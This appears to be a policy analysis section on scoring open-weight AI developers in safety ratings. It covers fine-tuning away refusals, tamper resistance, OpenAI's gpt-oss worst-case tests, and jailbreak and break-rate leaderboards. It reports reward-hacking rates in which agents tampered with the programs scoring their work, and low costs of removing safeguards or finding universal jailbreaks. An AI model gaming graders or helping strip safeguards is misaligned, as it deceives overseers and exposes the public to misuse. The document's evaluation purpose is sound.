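For **misuse monitoring**, a developer can search model-sharing platforms for altered versions of its model, test those that look dangerous, and give people a way to report harm. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the sharing platform Hugging Face has about 7,000 models fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Their makers often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated", so a basic search takes little effort. Outsiders also collect useful data, such as the download figures in *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures how widely people adopt open models.

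Unlabelled versions are harder to trace. Researchers can test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. Casper and colleagues say a single comparison takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would require millions. The methods also work less well when a model combines several parents or when someone deliberately hides where it came from. A developer could build an identifying mark into the weights, but fine-tuning or compressing the model can make it undetectable.

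The rater could give 0.25 if the developer has a public channel for incident reports, 0.5 if it also publishes what it received and how it responded, and 0.75 if it regularly searches for altered versions of its model. Full marks would require testing the most popular of these versions and publishing the results.

A developer could earn full marks on the tracking criterion and still know little about how people use its model. A search won't find altered copies that are never shared, and a count of uncensored models doesn't show what people do with them. Casper says that people who create child sexual abuse images favour open models because they can work offline, with few opportunities for anyone to intervene. Tracking would miss most of this activity, while a hosted service could detect and block some of it.

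**Jailbreak robustness** still applies after release, so a rater can keep it. A rater might replace it because a determined attacker will remove the model's refusals instead of trying to prompt around them. A rater who replaces it should do so for every open-weight developer and include its weight in ω.

Refusals can make a model's test scores misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology skills, the model scored above human experts.

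*The Safety Gap Toolkit* presents free software for measuring this difference. It compared dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards in two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, and found that the gap widened as the models got larger. A rater shouldn't use the gap itself as the score, though. A dangerous model that never refuses anything has no gap, because it has no safeguards to remove. The model's capability without safeguards is what matters to an attacker.

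If the rater scores capability, a weak model does well however careless its developer was. The rater can instead score whether the developer ran such tests, published the results and acted on them. Neither version measures how well the released model resists an unskilled user who may know a few jailbreak prompts but not how to fine-tune. The substitute also misses an effect on other companies' models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

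**Usage-based enforcement.** A developer can send legal letters to people who break its licence and ask platforms to remove altered models that violate it, but the platforms may refuse. After reports in May 2026 that people could strip the safeguards from Meta and Google models in minutes, GitHub defended hosting code that could be misused because it has educational value, according to the law firm Akerman. The rater should therefore give more weight to how consistently the developer acts on violations than to how many files are removed.

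A developer could avoid the criterion by choosing a licence that permits everything, since the developer would then have nothing to enforce. The rater should score that as zero instead of looking for another substitute. A developer also should not earn points for threatening researchers who study its model's weaknesses. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing.

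Takedowns make a dangerous version harder to find but, unlike closing an account, they don't cut off anyone who already has it.

**Security of the weights.** Before release, an open-weight developer can protect its weights as well as any hosted company does. After release, anyone can have the model, so safety depends on whether the developer was right to judge it safe to publish. A written explanation of that judgment, completed before release, can therefore substitute for security after release.

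For this criterion, a rater should look for a document about the particular model that gives the test results and the threshold for withholding the model, and names whoever made the decision. A general policy is not enough. According to Akerman, Meta's framework rules out publishing models that pose "catastrophic" risk unless the company has taken measures to reduce it. But Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it released no assessment of them against that framework.

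A well-documented release decision can still turn out to be wrong. If someone finds a new way to improve the model's dangerous capabilities a year later, the developer can't withdraw the weights. And if the scorecard already has a criterion on the release decision, as an earlier section recommended, the rater can't use it again here because of the "above and beyond" condition. Tests with the safeguards removed could also count towards both the jailbreak substitute and the release decision, so the rater has to separate the two, for example by scoring the testing under the jailbreak substitute and the reasoning under the release decision.

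### What open-weight developers report

Few developers publish enough to score well on these substitutes. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., RAND, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, which it calls proportional evaluation. The paper also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026, and finds that only one met all four practices and most met none.

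Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Six mentioned removing harmful material from the training data, or otherwise curating it for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned training to resist tampering, releasing the model in stages, or tracing altered versions. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it, and that they didn't intend the comparison as a scorecard. But a rater who gives credit only for published evidence would have to score most entries in the comparison zero.

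Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not independent, but they cover different samples, and the RAND review extends well into 2026. The one family that met all four practices matters for the equivalence test because it shows that a developer can meet them. Low scores on practices like these don't by themselves mean that the criteria are impossible to meet.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

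The most thoroughly documented example is OpenAI's work before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

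They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3. It also scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

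OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also documents how the company used the results to answer two questions: whether attackers could raise the larger model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. An internal advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High even after the hostile fine-tuning. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

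Outside reviewers had some influence on the tests. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the decision rested on OpenAI's own framework, without external oversight, and compared the model with a moving target. METR's review only partly answers the first objection, because METR could advise OpenAI but not stop the release. The moving target is a more serious problem. If every developer may publish a model that is 3 points more dangerous than the best existing one, ten releases can add 30 points, even though no single release looks like a large step. A rater should therefore give more credit for staying below a fixed threshold than for being only slightly more dangerous than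 the models already available.

If the substitute for jailbreak robustness scores whether a developer tests its models and publishes the results, OpenAI would deserve a high score for gpt-oss. It would score lower on tracing altered versions and releasing in stages, since Casper and colleagues found nothing about either in its documentation. Petropoulos and colleagues say that people have since published hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

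### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A rater might prefer to score the safeguards themselves by measuring how much effort it takes to remove them. At present, it usually takes little. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to resist tampering, and the UK AI Security Institute says dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an older Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing.

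Developers of new defences often report much better results than outsiders find. Casper and colleagues say that papers proposing a defence commonly claim it resists thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights). A rater should therefore rely on independent attacks of more than one kind, because a defence that stops one can fail against another. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes TamperBench, a set of tests that use such attacks. Saad Hossain, who led that work, says today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe once people can modify it.

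The most promising technique works earlier, by preventing the model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about potentially harmful biology from the training data. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as more than ten times the resistance of baseline methods applied after the main training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents.

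Filtering has several limits. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering seems to work for broad areas of scientific knowledge but not for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and researchers don't know how well it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. According to Casper and colleagues, even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) presents mathematical proofs that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will resist tampering.

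OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that halving, after Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, which may explain why *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger effect.

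### When nobody can earn a high mark

If the best available safeguard deserves only 0.2, substitution takes the rater a lot of extra work and gives almost the same result as scoring the criterion zero. With ω = 0.2, a developer that uses the best safeguard gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 points, and developers with weaker safeguards gain less.

The low score is accurate if the criterion measures protection, since an attacker can easily remove the safeguards whether or not the developer could have done better. The rater could instead score developers relative to the best one, so that a safeguard worth 0.2 would earn a 1 if no developer had a better one. The best developer would then gain 20 points instead of 4, even though someone with a little expertise could still remove its model's safeguards. This would reward good work, but readers would probably take the high score to mean that the model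 was hard to misuse.

Criteria that assess the developer's actions avoid much of this problem. Any developer with enough money and staff can test what a simulated attacker could do with its model, explain the release decision and answer incident reports, even though none can promise safeguards that last. Smaller developers may need outside help with the testing, since OpenAI's version assumed a budget of at least a million dollars. A rater could accept a cheaper test for a model that is clearly far from dangerous.

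The example below uses four equally weighted substitutes, each replacing a criterion that doesn't apply. Both invented developers have D = 0.65 and ω = 0.2.

| Substitute | Thorough developer | Typical developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and incident reports | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tests with safeguards removed | 0.9 | 0 |
| Licence enforcement and takedowns | 0.2 | 0 |
| Security before release and release decision | 0.6 | 0.2 |
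| Average (t) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The typical developer scores only 1 point higher than under the zero rule, while the thorough one scores 10 points higher. If most developers keep reporting as little as the RAND review found, substitution will leave most totals close to what they would be under the zero rule. It would still distinguish the few developers that do more, and the others could see how to improve their scores.

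### Lenient substitutes

A rater has more discretion under this rule than under the others, because they have to choose the substitute, decide how to score it and judge the evidence. Each choice can favour open-weight developers, even if the rater doesn't intend it.

The easiest mistake is to accept as a substitute something that developers already do. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, for example, have published filter models that people can run alongside their open-weight models. These filters, like the ones Mistral's customers can add, work only where someone chooses to run them, so they aren't equivalent to filtering prompts on a hosted service. They deserve credit for preventing accidental harm, but almost none for preventing deliberate misuse.

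The score also depends on the scale. Suppose the rater scores tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands, on a logarithmic scale with 0 for 10 steps and 1 for 100,000. A model that withstands 10,000 steps, as in *Deep Ignorance*, gets 0.75, and one that withstands 300 gets 0.37. If the rater instead measures the attack's cost as a share of the $1 million budget OpenAI assumed, a $50 attack gives a score of almost zero. With ω = 0.2, the choice of scale changes the 10,000-step model's total by 15 points.

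A rater can check whether a substitute is too lenient by scoring hosted developers on it too. If those developers average 0.4 on the original criterion and 0.7 on the substitute, the substitute is probably too easy, and the rater should raise its standard. This check works for dangerous-capability tests, which hosted developers can also run, but not for tracking altered copies, which a company that has never published weights has no reason to do.

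The rules from PCI DSS help with the rest. Whoever proposes a substitute shouldn't score it, and a developer shouldn't write its own. The rater should publish the list of substitutes and their scales before looking at any company, and report t in its own column next to the total. Readers who think a substitute is worth less than the rater does can then recalculate the total.

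## Using one test for all models or separate tables

The four rules so far differ in how they handle a criterion that doesn't apply to some developers. A rater can also avoid having such a criterion. The rater can rewrite it as an outcome that a tester can measure on any model, such as how often people get dangerous help from it, or rank open-weight and closed models in separate tables, so that the same criteria apply to every model in a table. In both cases ω is 0 and no developer needs an exemption.

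### From practices to outcomes

The criterion "The developer monitors its API for misuse" describes a practice. The matching outcome is how often people who try to misuse the model succeed, or how much money and effort they need. Hosted developers can improve that outcome with filters and monitoring, and open-weight developers can improve it through training. If the rater instead gives open-weight developers a substitute criterion, the rater has to show that it is as hard to meet as the original. An outcome test doesn't need that argument because it applies to every developer.

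Some criteria become useless when a rater rewrites them to measure outcomes. Usage-based enforcement, for example, would be scored by how quickly a repeat offender loses access to the model. Someone who has downloaded a copy never loses access, so every open-weight model would score zero, the same result as giving zero for criteria that don't apply. An outcome criterion can distinguish careful open-weight developers from careless ones only if something in the weights affects the outcome, as trained refusals do.

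Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) reported that results from the best-known capability tests were fairly standardised, but results from safety tests mostly were not. It tried to change that by running 24 models on the same five benchmarks. Three projects from the second half of 2026 also compare models from different developers, and they handle open weights in different ways.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

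Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

The company first chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These include cyberattacks, self-harm, harm to children, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context. Nvidia and Microsoft helped draw up the broader list of risks behind the index, and 24 other organisations supported the work. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, so it has a stake in what such an index covers.

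Each model takes five evaluations. Four come from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model's refusals hold when a request uses common techniques to get around them.

Each model has two rates: the share of harmful requests it refuses, and the share of harmless requests about the same subjects that it answers. The final score is a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first.

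The invented results below show how such a score works if refusals count for two thirds of a weighted average. The first three rows describe the same model. The filter in the second row blocks half of the model's harmful answers and 4% of its harmless ones.

| Version tested | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy, as released | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
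| Behind the developer's filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Local copy, refusals fine-tuned away | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| A different model that refuses everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |

*RefusalBench*, a study of how 18 leading models respond to biology research prompts, supports the decision to count both rates. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate, but it was the best at distinguishing more dangerous prompts from less dangerous ones, with a Youden's J of 0.787. Youden's J here is roughly the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of legitimate prompts that it refuses, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that refuses at random scores 0.

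### Where the model runs

The most important rule in the Safety Index for open-weight developers is that Artificial Analysis runs their models locally, without safety classifiers, while it tests closed models through their developers' own services. The aim is to simulate how a motivated person could use each model.

Only closed models therefore get credit for filters, which can have a large effect. In *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for models on Anthropic's API, and 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code. *RefusalBench* concludes that the effect probably comes from how people access the models, not from the weights.

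GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, sorts safeguards into three levels: changing the model itself by filtering its training data or training it further, monitoring and restricting access once it is in use, and testing it before deciding whether to release it. A local test gives developers credit only for changes to the model. A test through a developer's service also captures some of the monitoring and access restrictions, but a short series of prompts won't show whether the developer would notice an account that asks about weapons week after week.

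The rule makes sense as a measure of danger, because an attacker can avoid any filters on DeepSeek's service by downloading the model. But it is less useful to a business that plans to buy access through DeepSeek's API. Its staff would use the model behind DeepSeek's filters, and the index gives no credit for those filters or for any that a cloud company or the business itself might add.

A model can score a whole grade lower when it is tested without filters. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an older test by an industry consortium, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large received "Good" when a moderation system checked their output and "Fair" through the plain API.

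In another respect, the Safety Index is lenient towards open-weight models, because its stated conditions remove only the classifiers. A motivated attacker would also fine-tune the refusals away. In the invented example, the filter is worth 5 points and the refusals are worth 50, so an index that fully simulated the attacker would put almost every open-weight model near the bottom.

Such an index would also need a measure other than refusal rate. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, its model may answer an attacker's question without giving any useful help. Scoring by refusal rate would penalize the model for that answer, even though the attacker gained nothing. Grading how useful the answers are would fix this, but it takes more expertise than spotting a refusal.

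A rater with enough time could test each open-weight model three ways: through its developer's service, locally as released, and locally after hostile fine-tuning. The first result matters to customers, the second to people who run the model themselves, and the third to anyone worried about a capable attacker. Results for closed models need a note on settings, because two testers could get different results from the same prompt. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, its API refused any prompt that its safety system flagged, unless the tester turned on a fallback to an older model.

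### Break rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, also launched public ratings, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, including one on chemical misuse and one on biological misuse. Both cover 54 models and measure how often a single attempt, which can be one message or a longer conversation, gets past the safeguards.

Among three closed models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest break rates, 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. GPT-6.2 Sol had 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month, in which people tried to break 24 models without knowing which one they faced. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Nemotron is an open-weight model, but one model's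 result is weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

The tracker labels models as open-weight or closed, which makes the two groups easy to compare. But the label doesn't show whether an open-weight model was run with filters. Readers should check this before comparing its break rate with a closed model's, because the same weights can give different results with and without filters, as in the invented example above.

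Groups are easier to compare on the tracker's test of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating, such as by tampering with the program that scores the work. The user hasn't asked for anything harmful, so filters for harmful requests probably make little difference, and it matters less where the model runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

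Four of the 20 models on this test have open weights, and they cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.8% to 62.8% for the closed models. The two worst models on reward hacking were xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. The headline of Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), however, describes open models as "faring worst" in the tracker.

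The developer seems to matter more than the release policy. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and the best open-weight model cheated less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a closed model that cheated in 18.6% of runs. But four open-weight models are too few to be sure, and the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

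Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to developers, and it is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

### The cost of an attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard measures safeguards by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models.

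| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

All four models are closed, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives no rule for open-weight ones. FAR.AI argues that attackers will try one model after another until they break one, so everyone's security depends on the weakest advanced model available to attackers. That model may well be open-weight, which makes the missing rule a serious gap.

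An open-weight model would be placed on the same scale by the cost of finding a jailbreak or of fine-tuning the refusals away, whichever is lower. The fine-tuning attack on Llama 2-Chat 70B described earlier cost less than $200, which would put that model in the same range as Gemini 3.1 Pro no matter how well its refusals resisted jailbreaks. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but only the first attacker has to pay, because others can download the altered version for free. A developer that hosts its model can block a known jailbreak and so raise the cost again.

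The dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's software, so a rater would have to estimate the cost of fine-tuning on a similar basis. FAR.AI also assumes a low-effort attacker, but for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

FAR.AI also publishes a minimum standard, a list of attacks that any advanced model should withstand. Other developers' deployed defences already stop every attack on the list. According to FAR.AI, these defences include input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model can run without these defences, so the model may fail the standard even if its developer uses all of them in its own service.

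### Separate tables

Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a safety table on 3 December 2026 that covers only open-weight models. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen models, working as agents with tools, each handled every request five times in an isolated sandbox with no internet connection. Other AI models then judged whether each run had helped with the request.

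On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. All 15 developers had given up the same control over their models, so openness can't explain the twelvefold difference between the lowest and highest rates.

When each request was tried five times, the average share of requests that a model complied with at least once rose to 28.8%, and to 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If M3.1 Flash's tries had been independent, at least one of the five would have succeeded about 95% of the time, so a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. Repetition is still a bigger problem for open weights, because someone running a local copy has no account that can be suspended. A per-attempt break rate, like Gray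 Swan's, doesn't show this difference.

Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before eventually refusing. A test that checked only the final answer would count those cases as successes.

Artificial Analysis publishes an open-weights table too, but alongside its combined index. That is the better arrangement, because a reader who sees only a separate table can't tell how good its leader is. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 8.4% is second of 15 in Arena's table, but nobody can say from the table whether a typical closed model would comply in 1% of runs or 20%. Gray Swan's reward-hacking results show what happens when a combined ranking of 20 models becomes two tables:

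| Model | Runs with cheating | Place among all 20 | Place in its own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1st | 1st of 16 closed |
| Best open-weight model | 16.6% | 10th at best | 1st of 4 open |
| Worst open-weight model | 44.1% | 18th | 4th of 4 open |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 19th | 15th of 16 closed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 20th | 16th of 16 closed |

Separate tables would flatter open-weight developers by putting their best model first in its table, although at least nine closed models cheated less. They would also hide evidence in those developers' favour, because readers wouldn't see that every open-weight model did better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

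Arena plans to test closed models with the same method. The sandbox can stay offline, but a closed model's answers must come from its developer's servers, where filters may block some of the requests. Arena, like Artificial Analysis, will therefore have to decide what counts as the same test.

Separate tables also need a rule for borderline cases. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its capability index on 27 October, it named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model but noted that Moonshot hadn't released the weights yet. A safety tester couldn't have run the model locally that day. For a safety table, it makes sense to count a model as open-weight only once people can download its weights, because the developer controls all use of the model until then.

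Separate tables work less well for companies than for models. Only three of the companies that the Future of Life Institute rates had released the weights of their flagship, so the top company in an open-weight table would have beaten only two others. By comparison, the smallest peer group in the hospital ratings had 194 members. A company could also move between tables by changing its flagship, as Meta would have done when it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark.

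A separate table is most useful when the reader's decision already rules out one group of models. A clinic that has to keep patient records on its own computers can't use hosted models, so it loses little if the table leaves them out.

### What a model test can't rate

In these projects, both approaches rate models, but much of a safety scorecard rates companies. In the Future of Life Institute's index, only the domain on current harms draws heavily on tests of models. Even if a common test replaced that entire domain, five sixths of the overall grade would still depend on evidence about what the companies do. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the largest gaps between the leading companies and the rest were in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, all of which are outside the current harms domain.

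Outside testing before release is a good example. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes evidence on matters such as what early access a company gave the UK AI Security Institute and whether it keeps records of the testers' prompts. Anthropic, for instance, says that outside evaluators use a version of its API that stores nothing. Two models could have the same break rate even if one developer invited outside testers months before release and the other invited nobody.

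The two kinds of rating can also differ for the same company. Google DeepMind came third of nine in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, with 2.01 points, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. In the same month, FAR.AI reported that it could break Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's flagship model in that index, for less than $300. Both can be right, because a company can have better policies than most of its competitors and still ship a model with weak safeguards. eWeek describes the index as more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

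A model test also comes too late for a rater to judge the release decision by it. If a tester finds in December that people can easily misuse a model whose weights came out in October, the score is accurate but doesn't show whether the developer knew this, had checked for it, or had any reason to expect a better result. The rater still needs the separate criterion on the release decision.

A rater can limit the outcome test to the criteria that don't apply to every developer. In AI Lab Watch, for example, the test could replace the criteria on preventing misuse through an API and take their 12% of the weight. The criteria on risk assessment and planning could stay as they are, since they already apply to every developer.

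## How each rule changes the ranking

The rule for scoring the inapplicable share ω affects an open-weight developer's total but not that of a rival that only hosts its own model, because every criterion applies to the rival. Changing the rule can therefore reverse their order, but only if their totals are close enough.

### The conditions for a reversal

Let C be the closed rival's total. The open-weight developer has D if the rater drops the inapplicable criteria and (1 − ω) × D if the rater scores them zero, so the choice between these two rules decides the order when:

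(1 − ω) × D < C < D

Suppose the not-applicable criteria carry 24% of the total weight (ω = 0.24) and the open-weight developer scores 0.40 when they are dropped (D = 0.40). Scoring those criteria as zero lowers the developer's total to 0.76 × 0.40 = 0.304, so a rival with a total between 0.304 and 0.40 ranks below the developer under dropping but above it under the zero rule. Giving full marks on those criteria raises the developer's total to 0.304 + 0.24 = 0.544, which also puts it ahead of rivals between 0.40 and 0.544.

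A substitute criterion can produce any total from 0.304 to 0.544. The score *t* that the developer needs on the substitute to draw level with the rival is:

t = (C − (1 − ω) × D) ÷ ω

The table applies this to four possible rivals.

| Rival's total (C) | Zero | Dropped | Full marks | Substitute score needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Open-weight developer ahead | Ahead | Ahead | None, already ahead |
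| 0.35 | Behind | Ahead | Ahead | 0.19 |
| 0.45 | Behind | Behind | Ahead | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | Behind | Behind | Behind | Out of reach |

The break-even score also helps show whether a reversal is misleading. It is the score the rival would have on the hosted controls if the two companies tied on the criteria they share. In the second row, it is 0.19. If the rival scored 0.10 on its controls, its average on the shared criteria is (0.35 − 0.24 × 0.10) ÷ 0.76 = 0.43, compared with the open-weight developer's 0.40. The rival then did better on the shared criteria and also has some controls, so dropping the hosted-control criteria puts the wrong company first.

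If the rival scored 0.30 on its controls, its average on the shared criteria is only 0.37. In that case, the open-weight developer did better on those criteria, but the rival's users have protections that users of a downloaded copy lack. Which company should rank first depends on whether the scorecard is meant to measure the developers' conduct or the protection their users have.

Published ratings often show only totals, so a version of the condition that needs only totals is useful. If an open-weight developer scored zero on every inapplicable criterion and has a total of T, dropping those criteria raises its total to T ÷ (1 − ω). It passes a rival at C when:

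ω > 1 − T ÷ C

A developer scoring 0.32 would pass a rival at 0.35 only if more than 0.09 of its criteria were inapplicable, and would pass a rival at 0.60 only if more than 0.47 were.

Dropping the not-applicable criteria multiplies a developer's total, so it does little for a developer that scored badly on everything else. Giving full marks adds ω to the total regardless of the developer's other scores. With ω = 0.24, a developer with 5% under the zero rule gets 6.6% if the rater drops the criteria and 29% if the rater gives full marks. This difference has a large effect on real scorecards because several open-weight developers have very low scores.

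Two open-weight developers can also swap places if only one of them runs a service, because their inapplicable shares then differ. Suppose the developer without a service has D = 0.40 and ω = 0.24, and the developer with one has D = 0.33 and ω = 0.04. Under the zero rule, the developer with a service leads by 0.317 to 0.304. If the rater drops the inapplicable criteria, it trails by 0.33 to 0.40. If the rater instead gives every inapplicable criterion the same fixed score, the two developers tie when that score is only 0.064.

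### AI Lab Watch in July 2025

A third-party copy of the AI Lab Watch scorecard, current to 13 July 2025, gives every company's score in every category, so anyone can recalculate the totals. The scorecard is now a historical example because Meta has replaced its open-weight flagship model with a closed one.

Meta and DeepSeek both scored 0% for misuse prevention and for security, which together carry 24% of the weight. The published totals are therefore the same as those under the zero rule. The table treats both categories as entirely inapplicable to the two companies and shows each total in percent, with the rank in brackets.

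| Company | Zero, as published | Dropped | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27.5 (1) | 27.5 (1) | 27.5 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 21.0 (2) | 21.0 (2) | 21.0 (4) |
| OpenAI | 17.4 (3) | 17.4 (3) | 17.4 (5) |
| Meta | 4.6 (4) | 6.1 (4) | 28.6 (1) |
| xAI | 2.9 (joint 5) | 2.9 (joint 5) | 2.9 (joint 6) |
| Microsoft | 2.9 (joint 5) | 2.9 (joint 5) | 2.9 (joint 6) |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 (7) | 2.0 (7) | 25.5 (3) |

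The site shows whole numbers. The decimals here come from multiplying its rounded category scores by their weights. Rounding can move a total by up to half a point, which is probably why DeepSeek scores 1.5% here and 1% on the site.

Dropping the two categories changes no ranks. Meta would have needed an inapplicable share of about 0.74 to pass OpenAI, and DeepSeek about 0.46 to pass Microsoft. Both companies scored too low on the remaining categories for the rule to move them up. Meta's best result was 28% for boosting safety research, and it scored 2% or less in the other four.

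Giving full marks for not-applicable criteria would have moved Meta from fourth to first and DeepSeek from last to third, ahead of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepSeek scored 0% for risk assessment, risk information sharing and planning, so almost its entire total of 25.5% would have come from criteria on which it did nothing. That ranking would not be credible, which is a good practical argument against giving full marks while the danger remains.

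An inapplicable share of 0.24 is an upper bound. The stricter reading in the section on applicability, which uses a made-up split of security into three parts, gives a share of only 0.04. If the rater gave both companies full marks for that smaller share, Meta would score 8.6% and stay fourth, while DeepSeek would score 5.5% and still rise from last to fifth. Full marks can therefore change ranks near the bottom of this scorecard even when the rater is strict about what doesn't apply.

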